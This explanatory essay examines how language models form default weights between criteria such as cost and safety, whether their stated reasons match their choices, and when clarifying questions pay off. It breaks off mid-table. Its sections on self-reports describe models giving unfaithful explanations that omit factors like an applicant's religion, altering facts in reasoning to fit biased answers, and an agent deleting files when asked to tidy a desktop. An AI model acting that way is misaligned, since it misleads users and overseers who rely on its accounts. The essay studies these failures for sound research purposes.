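Raters may undervalue clarifying questions because they usually judge a single reply, while a question helps only in the next one. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues conjecture that this is why GPT-4 usually answered at once, even when a request lacked important details. Fine-tuning examples without questions could produce the same habit.

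A model can learn a weight from preference data even if no rater holds it. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the raters were politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those requests. A reward model might still learn to penalise it in all requests, including those from a buyer who cares about it.

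Preference comparisons can teach a model how to weigh a tradeoff only when the two answers differ on it. If both answers recommend budget hotels, the rater's choice doesn't show how they weigh price against comfort. Bhatia and colleagues found the same limit with opinions. Standard preference data barely changed the stances their models had picked up in fine-tuning, and in most pairs the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances. When the researchers generated pairs with opposite stances and marked the supportive answer as better, DPO raised the probability that a small Llama 3 model would support immigration by 53 points.

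### The influence of the starting model

Reward models usually start out as language models and keep some of the original model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. They had each one score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and similar questions. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

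The gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during a training run on 77,000 comparisons but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and Qwen. Both models were trained on the same comparisons, so the difference must come from the starting models. Christian and colleagues found the same split in versions of Llama and Gemma that had only been through pretraining.

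In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer to tracking weights through training. In their test, someone who has baked a bad cake asks for an opinion of it, and the model picks a reply such as "not amazing". They explained the choices with a weighted sum of three goals: giving accurate information, being kind, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two.

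In one study, researchers ran preference training with every combination of two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights the models gave to honesty and kindness changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model appeared to affect the result more than the feedback or the method did. Two models trained on the same feedback may therefore still give different advice about vendors, though that advice involves weighing cost against safety, which is very different from weighing honesty against kindness.

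Preference training has a clearer effect on brand recommendations. When 102 models had to name a running shoe brand, they most often named Nike, but when they had to recommend several and then pick one, they most often picked Brooks. The most common brand differed between the two tasks in 26 of 42 product categories. For these 26, Parikh measured how often three openly documented models favoured the brand most often picked over the one most often named.

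| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | Change in preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points |

This is almost the reverse of what Bhatia and colleagues found for opinions, which changed mostly in fine-tuning. It is also harder to explain, because the preference data hardly mentions these brands. In 260,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs, Parikh found only three requests for advice in which the preferred answer named the brand that models usually pick. Choices unrelated to brands changed too. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B picked pesto 5 per cent of the time after pretraining and 67 per cent after preference training. The pairs seem to have taught the model a general idea of what a better answer looks like, which it then applied to subjects they never covered.

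These figures measure which brands models prefer, not how much weight they give each criterion. Models that prefer Signal to WhatsApp may give weight to privacy, or they may have learned that good advice avoids the obvious answer.

### Written specifications and their gaps

Many developers also describe how their models should behave in a document called a specification or constitution. They can train a model on answers that follow the document, or have another model score how well each answer complies. A specification could state default weights, for instance by instructing the model to put safety before cost unless the user says otherwise. If it doesn't specify how to resolve a conflict between criteria, the weights depend on how people and models apply it.

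In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for gaps in model specs. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four developers answered more than 300,000 of these requests, and Claude 4 Opus helped rate how strongly each answer favoured each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. The models' answers diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases.

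The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, which was the only detailed one publicly available at the time. Three models acted as judges and decided by majority. The table compares 1,000 random requests with 1,000 on which the five models strongly disagreed.

| Result for the five models | Random requests | Strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
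| At least one does not clearly comply | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| None clearly complies | 1.1% | 5.1% |

When five models give very different answers, at least one is likely to break a rule, but if the rule is clear, one should usually comply. A failure by all five, as in the last row, therefore suggests a problem with the rule. Some of these failures came from contradictory principles and others from vague wording. In a request about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges found that both broke the instruction to take an objective point of view.

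The specification was sometimes also too loose for the judges to distinguish between answers. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the models refused and only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, but the judges passed every answer.

Even the judges often disagreed about what the specification required. Any two reached the same verdict on 68 to 77 per cent of answers. A developer that used such judges in training could train its model to handle the same conflict in different ways.

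These results link gaps in the text to disagreement between models, but they don't prove that the gaps cause it. Some requests may just be harder, which would increase both disagreement and rule-breaking. A direct test would be to rewrite one unclear rule, retrain the model and see whether its answers become more consistent.

On the disputed requests, the models' priorities often differed by developer. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than the others, while OpenAI's models tended towards efficiency. Business effectiveness showed no clear pattern by developer, but some models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers pay less attention to values like this one when they shape a model's character. They also note that the differences could come from pretraining or feedback as well as from the specifications.

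### Can a grader pass on its own weights?

In reinforcement learning, a language model often grades the answers. Suppose its instructions tell it to reward sound purchasing advice but don't rank cost against safety. One answer recommends the cheap vendor and another recommends the safe one. Models that act as judges often pick a winner even when the criteria don't determine one, so the grader may consistently score the answer with the safe vendor slightly higher. The model it grades would then learn to recommend safe vendors, although nobody had decided that it should.

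Even a small lean could have a large effect. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Under the standard formula, which Christian and colleagues also use, the ideal result of such training is

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{safe})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{cheap})} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\text{safe})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{cheap})} \times e^{\beta\,(r_{\text{safe}} - r_{\text{cheap}})}$$

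Here r is the grader's score, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If a model used to recommend each vendor half the time, and the grader scores the safe one one point higher, the model should end up recommending the safe vendor 62 per cent of the time with β at 0.5, and 88 per cent with β at 2.

The closest thing to a test of this hypothesis concerns brands. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu 3's preference data. Parikh identified the categories in which GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the one Tulu 3 favoured after pretraining, then had Tulu 3 choose between the two. Preference training had moved its choices 8 points towards GPT-4o's brand, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 14.

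The result fits the hypothesis but could have another cause. Preference training moved Tulu 3 towards the brands that most models pick, and GPT-4o may simply pick the same ones. Parikh also had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. The shift happened during DPO, and the reinforcement learning that followed barely changed Tulu 3's choices.

A strong penalty can also stop a grader's preferences from affecting the model. Bhatia and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to train a small Llama 3 model on pairs of responses that took opposite stances on immigration. The model's stance hardly changed, whichever side they had marked as better, but it changed more when they weakened the penalty.

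Researchers could test whether a model learns its default weights from its grader by training two copies of the model on the same purchasing tasks, with no stated priorities. One copy's grader would favour low cost and the other's would favour safety. If the copies then chose different vendors, they would have learned their weights from the graders.

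## Whether a model can report the weights it used

The quickest way to learn a model's default weights would be to ask the model. A manager who has received a recommendation for vendor A could ask "How much did you weigh cost against safety?" and get an answer in seconds, whereas estimating the weights from the model's choices takes many comparisons.

If a user asks a model whether safety matters more than price and it answers yes, she has the model's stated priority. If she asks why it recommended vendor A and it mentions A's low price and adequate safety record, she has a stated reason for one choice. Either answer may differ from the weights implied by the tradeoffs the model makes over many pairs of vendors. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows this contrast between statements and choices from economics, where researchers have long known that people's stated preferences tend to reflect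 their ideals and often differ from what they choose.

### Comparing a report with the choices

To check a model's account, researchers ask it to give each attribute a numerical weight, use a logit model to estimate the weights implied by its choices, and correlate the two sets. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means that attributes with higher reported weights tend to have lower estimated weights. The model has to report and choose in separate conversations, or it could work out its weights by reading its own earlier choices.

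A model's reported weights can be misleading even if they correlate perfectly with the weights implied by its choices. Suppose the choices imply weights of 20, 40 and 60, and the model reports 60, 70 and 80. The correlation is 1, but the least important criterion has three-quarters of the weight of the most important one according to the report, and only a third according to the choices. Errors in estimating weights from the choices usually lower the correlation, so a mediocre correlation may be partly due to having too few choices.

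### Stated priorities among values

*Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) compared the values models state with how the models rank software requirements. The researchers gave four tasks to eight models, including o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and ran each prompt 50 times. In the first three tasks, the models picked the five most important of 12 values, rated values in four settings (medicine, banking, marketing and streaming), and decided between conflicting values. In the fourth, they ranked requirements that each represented a value.

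When values conflicted, the models put safety above human autonomy and generally put privacy and fairness above performance. They also put safety above autonomy in the requirements, but their preference for privacy over performance was much less stable, and performance came first or second in every setting except banking.

Yamani and colleagues also report that 78 per cent of the ranks in the last task were within two places of the ranks from the importance ratings. This is weak agreement, because with six values, random ranks would fall within two places 67 per cent of the time. Exact matches made up 17.7 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance.

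The models' answers about performance may be consistent. A system that predicts credit defaults badly is useless however well it protects privacy, so an engineer could rank accuracy first and still refuse to give up privacy for a small gain in accuracy. But even the stated answers were inconsistent with each other, since safety was among the top five values in 98 per cent of runs but got the second-lowest importance ratings across the four settings. These models are about two years old, but the problem of comparing answers to different questions applies to newer ones too.

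### Why general answers predict choices poorly

The manager can't tell from a statement like "safety matters more than cost" how much more the model would pay for a safer vendor.

When a model is asked which of two values matters more, the most accurate general answer is often "it depends". Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract, then to resolve 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflicted. When the models had to pick a side in both parts, the match between the two resulting rankings varied widely. Allowing "equal" or "depends" in the abstract questions raised the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7, because only its clearer preferences then counted. When the dilemmas also allowed these answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they made too few definite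 choices to produce a reliable ranking. The gap between stated and implied priorities therefore depends partly on which answers researchers allow.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and repeated the dilemmas. This rarely brought the choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it. Earlier research they cite found that such instructions improved agreement by about 23 per cent with three values but only 4 per cent with six. A manager with three criteria may have more success than one with six, but she can't assume that a model will follow a list of priorities just because it wrote them.

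A value can also appear in a model's reasoning without determining its choice. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) describes agents that were told to respect a value, such as sustainability, while using websites. The agents named the value and identified the responsible options, but then tended to settle for an expedient choice that was easy to justify.

A model's general statements about its values may not help a buyer choose between models. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites research from 2026 in which models' stated values agreed almost perfectly, far more than people's did, although the models' behaviour often departed from those values.

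### Weights that researchers taught the models

A fairer test is to ask a model how much weight it gives particular attributes in a particular kind of choice. *Self-Interpretability* did this in fine-tuning experiments where the researchers knew the weights because they had chosen them. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 example choices for each character without showing them the weights.

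The researchers then asked the models to imagine making a new choice for a character and to report only how heavily they weighted each attribute. In a second round of training, they showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Taught weights and implied weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported and implied weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
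| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports by the original models and the fine-tuned models' implied weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row shows that the models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, since the original models' reports were almost unrelated to those weights. For comparison, the best result the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

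Default weights come from ordinary training, so a model that can report weights it was taught may not be able to report its defaults. A third experiment tested this with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never learned, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlation between reported and implied weights was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini before the training on correct reports, and 0.71 and 0.70 afterwards.

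This is the best evidence that models can learn to report weights from ordinary training, but the weights were not random, so a model could draw on common sense to report them. A model that knows most people like cheap, tasty cereal can use that knowledge both to choose for Valjean and to describe the choice, without any insight into how it chose. The training may have taught it to express such common sense more accurately on a scale from −100 to 100. Common sense would help least when a model's weights are unusual, which is when a principal most needs to know them.

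### Choices can change before reports do

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models and followed the results through training. Early on, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already correlated at 0.82 with the taught weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. After three times as much training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. An update could therefore change a model's choices before the model's reports reflect the change.

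Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose almost as well, but their reports didn't become accurate. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports and choices were negatively correlated by the end. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why.

A report is grounded if it comes from the same process as the choice it describes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning might have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model then retrieves without monitoring how it decides. Such a report would be accurate but not grounded, and it could become wrong if later training changed the choices but not the stored fact.

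Atkinson and colleagues tested for grounding by measuring how much each part of the fine-tuned component contributed to choices and to reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate reports relied on some of the same parts of the component as the choices. But scores varied so much within each group that a low score is weak evidence about an individual model.

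### Factors that a model doesn't mention

A report of the weights given to five factors can't reveal a sixth factor that nobody asked about. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched for such factors in seven models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. An automated system proposed factors that might matter and edited each application to strengthen or remove one of them. It then checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's written reasoning cited the factor. The study counted a factor as unmentioned if it had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

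Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application but approved it when a sentence about the applicant's religion was added, with no change to the finances. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable when rejecting the application and as outweighed by good credit when approving it, and it cited religion in neither decision. Across 2,500 applications, a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and Claude cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed.

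Other factors were closer to ordinary criteria. Two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3 to 4 percentage points more often, without mentioning tone in their explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that an unmentioned factor can be legitimate. A lender may or may not want to count formal writing, but it can't make that choice if the explanation mentions only income and debt.

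Arcuschin and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a related model that wasn't trained to reason before answering, and found the same number of unmentioned factors in their loan decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast was more open about applicants' backgrounds than the other models, but in loan decisions it called those details irrelevant, so its mentions of them don't establish how much they counted.

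The debt-to-income example also shows how a model can give a plausible reason for a decision that something else influenced. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found related behaviour in models with and without extended reasoning. The version of a question biased the models' answers, and some models altered facts between versions to support the answer. The bias was partly detectable inside the models before the reasoning began. This is a more serious problem than GPT-6.1-sol's tendency to omit the premise behind a verdict, which Pan and colleagues measured, because a fluent but wrong reason is harder for a reader to notice than a missing one.

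### Explanations still carry information

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help someone predict a model's next choice. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, to classify cases such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

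$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 75 to 83 per cent, for example, the gain is 8 of a possible 25 points, or 32 per cent. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 per cent.

Most of the gain from explanations didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the GPT-5 models' explanations with ones from other families' models that had given the same answers, the gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. The difference was even smaller for the other families. An explanation may therefore help mainly because it gives a sensible reason that many models would act on. If so, it would help less where a model's weights are unusual.

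Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least in moral dilemmas like this one, with an average gain of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for diabetes cases.

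Training can improve some kinds of self-report more than others. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two Qwen models to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. Their predictions improved on new conversations and on a different kind of test, in which a hint in the prompt might have swayed the answer. The models were also trained to write free-form explanations, which helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

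Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that a model had special access to its own workings. A Llama model trained on data about a Qwen model predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations, but they tested explanations that models gave without special training, so the two results don't directly conflict.

### Using a model's account

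No published experiment appears to have compared the weights a leading current reasoning model reports with the weights its choices imply when it chooses for someone who has stated no priorities. Until one does, a reported weight is a hypothesis that a manager can test. For example, she can ask the model whether it would still recommend A if A cost 10 per cent more, then raise the price by that amount and ask for a recommendation several times in new conversations.

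She can also check whether the reported weights support the recommendation. If the model recommends vendor B and reports weights of 0.6 for cost and 0.2 each for safety and speed, the two are inconsistent, because those weights favour A by 7.4 to 5.8. If it reports 0.6 for safety and 0.2 each for the other two, B comes first, and she can decide whether those weights suit her. For this one purchase, it hardly matters whether the model used the weights or made them up afterwards.

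Whether a model can report the weights it used matters to an employer who lets it screen thousands of applicants. The employer could accept the reason given for every rejection while a factor that none of the reasons mention shifts the shortlist by several percentage points. The employer could detect this by changing one detail at a time in a sample of applications, but not by reading the explanations.

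## Asking, answering conditionally or deciding

If the model's first reply dealt with the missing priorities, the manager wouldn't need to ask afterwards how it weighted the criteria. The model can ask about the priorities, cover several possibilities, choose a vendor and state what it assumed, or choose without stating its assumptions. The table shows each reply to "rank these three vendors", where A is the cheapest, B the safest and C the fastest.

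| Response | What the manager reads |
|---|---|
| Ask | "Which matters most to you: price, safety or speed?" |
| Answer conditionally | "If price matters most: A, C, B. If safety matters most: B, C, A. If all three count equally: C, with A and B tied." |
| Choose and state the assumption | "C, assuming that price, safety and speed count equally. If price matters far more than the rest, take A." |
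| Choose silently | "C is the best of the three." |

If the model asks the question, the manager has to send another message before she learns anything. The conditional answer avoids this, but she has to find the line that applies to her. It also shows that C comes first or second under all three priorities, which is useful if her colleagues disagree about them. A longer list needn't make a conditional answer unmanageable, because the model needs a line only for each vendor that could plausibly win. When the Denver police were choosing a bullet, only three of the 80 candidates could plausibly have won.

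Herlihy and colleagues classify chatbot replies in a similar way, by how useful they are and how much effort they require from the user. They distinguish a reply with up to three questions from an "interrogation" with more than three, which they think no sensible user would put up with.

### Correct, unbiased and decisive

Venugopal argues that no reply to such a request can be correct, unbiased and decisive at once. The argument is based on a theorem about databases spread over several machines. When the connection between the machines fails, the database must either refuse some requests or risk giving out-of-date answers. In Venugopal's version, the missing criteria take the place of the broken connection.

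Under the argument's strict definitions, a reply is correct if it follows logically from the facts in the request. It is unbiased if it presents an option as the single best only when those facts or a stated assumption support doing so. It is decisive if it gives a concrete answer instead of only asking a question or refusing.

The vendors' scores don't imply that A, B or C is best, so naming any of them is incorrect in this sense. No reply can therefore be both correct and decisive, whether or not it is biased. Venugopal's proof also treats naming any option as biased, so no reply can be both unbiased and decisive. The model can be either decisive or both correct and unbiased, unlike in a usual trilemma, where giving up any one goal makes the other two possible.

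The proof is also stricter than the definitions. The reply "C, assuming that price, safety and speed count equally" states its assumption, so it is unbiased under the definition but not in the proof. It also gives a concrete answer, and if we read it as "if the weights are equal, C is best", it follows from the scores by arithmetic. A reply that states its assumption can therefore meet all three definitions. The impossibility applies to replies that give only a name, as when a program allows a model to return only "A", "B" or "C".

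A stated assumption can still be wrong, and a manager who cares most about safety may read no further than the letter C. Venugopal accepts that practical systems will need looser standards and proposes a policy:

- answer directly if only one answer fits the request
- ask if the user has supplied no criterion
- answer conditionally if several criteria are plausible
- recommend an option and state the assumption if the user needs a decision.

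The vendor request meets the last three conditions at once, so the policy doesn't determine which reply to give. The choice depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong guess would be.

### When a question is worth its cost

A model should ask when the expected loss from a wrong weighting exceeds the cost of interrupting:

$$\sum_k p_k L_k > c$$

Here p is the probability that the manager has a particular set of priorities, L is what she would lose under those priorities if the model acted on its best guess, and c is what she would lose by being asked the question.

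Suppose the model thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she weights the criteria equally, a 30 per cent chance that she gives price a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, and a 10 per cent chance that she gives safety 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. Suppose also that each point on the cost score corresponds to $300 in price. The loss is the discount that would make C as attractive to her as the vendor she would have chosen.

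If price matters most, C trails A by 0.8 points overall. A $300 discount raises C's overall score by 0.6 points, so a $400 discount would close the gap. If safety matters most, C trails B by 0.8 points, but a $300 discount raises C's score by only 0.2 points, so closing the gap would take a $1,200 discount.

| Her priorities | Probability | Her best vendor | Loss if she gets C | Probability × loss |
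|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | C | $0 | $0 |
| Price first | 30% | A | $400 | $120 |
| Safety first | 10% | B | $1,200 | $120 |

The expected loss is $240 from choosing C and at least $600 from choosing A or B. If the question takes five minutes of her time, at $60 an hour, it costs $5 and is well worth asking. If the vendors sell stationery instead and a point on the cost score is worth only $3, the expected loss from choosing C is $2.40, and the model should choose C without asking.

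This calculation assumes that she can answer. If she has a clear answer only half the time, asking saves $120 on average. Waiting can also cost more than answering does. An agent working overnight might have to stop until morning. If that delay costs $500, the agent should pick C and state its assumption, provided she can still reverse the choice.

Stating the assumption also reduces the benefit of asking a question. If the manager would notice and correct a wrong assumption half the time, stating it lowers the expected loss from the $240 of a silent choice to $120, before counting the trouble of the correction. The model should compare asking with the $120 figure. Choosing silently saves only a sentence, so it is rarely the best option when the right choice is in doubt.

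The probabilities are the weak point because they are the model's own guesses. A model that assigns a probability of 100% to everyone weighting the criteria equally would never ask.

What the model asks also matters. Asking whether price makes up at least half of her decision could settle the choice, but asking for her preferred payment date wouldn't help the model choose a vendor unless the vendors differ on it. If she finds it hard to describe her weights, she can choose between two of the vendors instead, which also narrows the range of possible weights.

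### How well agents decide when to ask

Language models seldom ask clarifying questions unless prompted to. GPT-4 usually answered directly even when important details were missing, and Claude Code asked the user instead of choosing a tool in less than 6 per cent of responses. Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model classified more than 23 per cent as missing something important enough to make a good answer difficult.

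They then tested two remedies on requests for recommendations from simulated users. One was a fixed instruction that encouraged the chatbot to clarify when appropriate. The other learned from past conversations which instruction to use at each point. Both outperformed the chatbot's usual behaviour when requests left out some of the user's constraints, but the advantage disappeared as the requests became more complete. The measure included a penalty for the user's effort, but used the length of the reply as a proxy for that effort.

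More recent work on coding agents has tried to reduce both missed and unnecessary questions. According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents left to decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. An older method, ClarifyGPT, has a model write several programs for the same request and asks about differences in how they behave, but many of its questions are unnecessary. Like ClarifyGPT, CONTRA looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, but it then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it had the highest F1 score of the four methods compared on each of four agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. F1 combines the share of necessary questions that an agent asks with the share of its questions that are necessary, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

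The same approach would work for vendors. A model could rank them under several plausible sets of weights and ask the user about priorities only if the top-ranked vendor differs between them.

Training can also make agents ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent on the value of clarification, and the agent asked before answering 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Its decisions about whether to ask were right for 83.95 per cent of vague and complete instructions combined. If both figures count the same decisions, the agent must have asked needless questions about more than 16 per cent of the complete instructions. A manager who sends dozens of well-specified requests a day could find those questions more annoying than an occasional wrong assumption.

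The missing details in these tests are already settled, but in the vendor request they may not be. *ClarEval* (2026) creates vague programming tasks by removing or blurring parts of complete ones, so each missing detail has a correct value. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the coding agent questions a simulated client that has the full requirements, and a supervisor agent checks every reply for accuracy. A real manager may not know how much she would pay for safety until she sees that the cheapest vendor is the least safe. A conditional answer shows her this tradeoff, but a question asked before she has seen the scores does not.

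*Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 software tasks with missing information to examine which kinds of information are most closely linked to success and, separately, which questions users can answer. Both affect the value of asking, because a question about something crucial is useless if the user can't answer it.

SWE-Clar also scores what the agent learned from the client separately from whether its software passes acceptance tests. An equivalent test for purchasing would check whether a model that has learned the manager's priorities then applies them. It might not, since models given their own stated ranking of values often failed to follow it.

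### Stating everything in advance

The principal could avoid the questions by writing a more complete request. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps developers, who write a prompt once and use it for many customers. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Three people had judged each requirement important. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements, and automated checks measured how often the outputs of Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met the stated and unstated ones.

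In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. The figure was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9 per cent for those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. Models seem to supply what nearly everyone wants more reliably than what depends on the situation. A buyer's priorities depend on the situation, so models are probably less reliable at meeting them too.

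Models also met unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones. When developers switched to another version of a model, accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim, even with the same prompts. Across prompts that listed different requirements, accuracy varied more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

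Developers may not notice such a change by reading a few outputs. Yang and colleagues calculate how many they would have to read to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one violation. If a requirement applies to 20 per cent of inputs, the model violates it half the time, and the developer always recognises a violation, one output in ten will reveal the problem. The number of outputs needed is

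$$N = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.95)}{\ln(1 - 0.2 \times 0.5)} \approx 28.4$$

so the developer would have to read 29. A shift in default weights would be harder to spot, because a recommendation based on the wrong weights can look perfectly sensible.

Stating every requirement in the prompt made the models less likely to follow them. The models met 98.7 per cent of requirements when a prompt stated only one, but with 19 in the same prompt the figure fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama. Some of the requirements conflicted, and the models overlooked others. An automated search for the best subset of requirements to state improved accuracy by 3.8 per cent on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40 per cent. Newer models may cope better with long lists.

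The manager can still state her priorities despite these results, because one sentence ranking price, safety and speed is much shorter than a list of 19 requirements. Yang and colleagues also consider missing details less serious for someone who needs only one satisfactory answer. The results matter more to a company that builds a purchasing assistant. The company should state the few priorities that change which vendor wins, leave out instructions for things the model already does without being told, and check both after every update.

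### Developers' rules for unstated priorities

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to look beyond the literal request. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions "don't explicitly address".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's limit on this freedom. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". By the same reasoning, a model that predicts a manager will care most about safety should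 present that prediction as a guess.

Mowshowitz also summarises the Spec's guidance on ambiguous requests, which is to cover the different possibilities where possible and seek clarification as needed. This favours a conditional answer or a question over a silent choice. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec's commitment to honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. That commitment also favours answering conditionally or asking.

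Other guidance favours going ahead. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI expects agents to "fill in details autonomously" while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The previous version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) illustrates the risk of side effects with an assistant that deletes all the files when a user asks for a tidier desktop. An agent could therefore rank the vendors under assumed weights but should be much more careful about signing a contract with one of them.

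According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec also says a model should work information from past conversations and memories into its answer silently or naturally where possible, without generalising too far from it. This is convenient when a model remembers that a user is vegetarian. But if it remembers that the manager chose the cheapest vendor last year and silently gives price more weight this year, she can't correct it when this year's purchase is different. Saying "I've put price first, as you did last year" would let her do so.

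Anthropic relies even more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules" and aims to give Claude enough understanding to act well in situations that rules don't anticipate. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider the goal behind a request and the unstated standards a good answer should meet. This can help Claude infer that a hospital buying ventilators cares about safety, but not how much extra the hospital would pay for it.

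The same gap remains in OpenAI's guidance. A model could follow the advice on intent and ambiguity and still not know how to weigh the criteria when choosing between A, B and C, or whether the choice is important enough to justify a question. Worked examples could fill some of the gap, but Mowshowitz complains that several principles already support the answers in many of the new ones, so they teach little about difficult cases. The vendor request would be a better example, particularly if OpenAI showed how the right reply changes from a $50 order to a $50,000 one. Even then, the models might not follow the guidance consistently. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

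## Whether developers and deployers should disclose default weights

An assumption stated in an answer helps only the person who reads that answer. A head of purchasing who has to choose an assistant for 200 managers needs to know how the model usually weighs cost against safety when users don't specify how. So does a supplier who keeps losing contracts and wonders why.

The developer could publish the model's measured default weights in its documentation. The deployer, meaning the firm that builds the model into a product or uses it to make decisions, could publish a notice explaining how it uses the model. Independent auditors could check both. No major developer appears to publish such weights yet.

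### What a useful entry would contain

The table shows what a developer might publish about vendor choices. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
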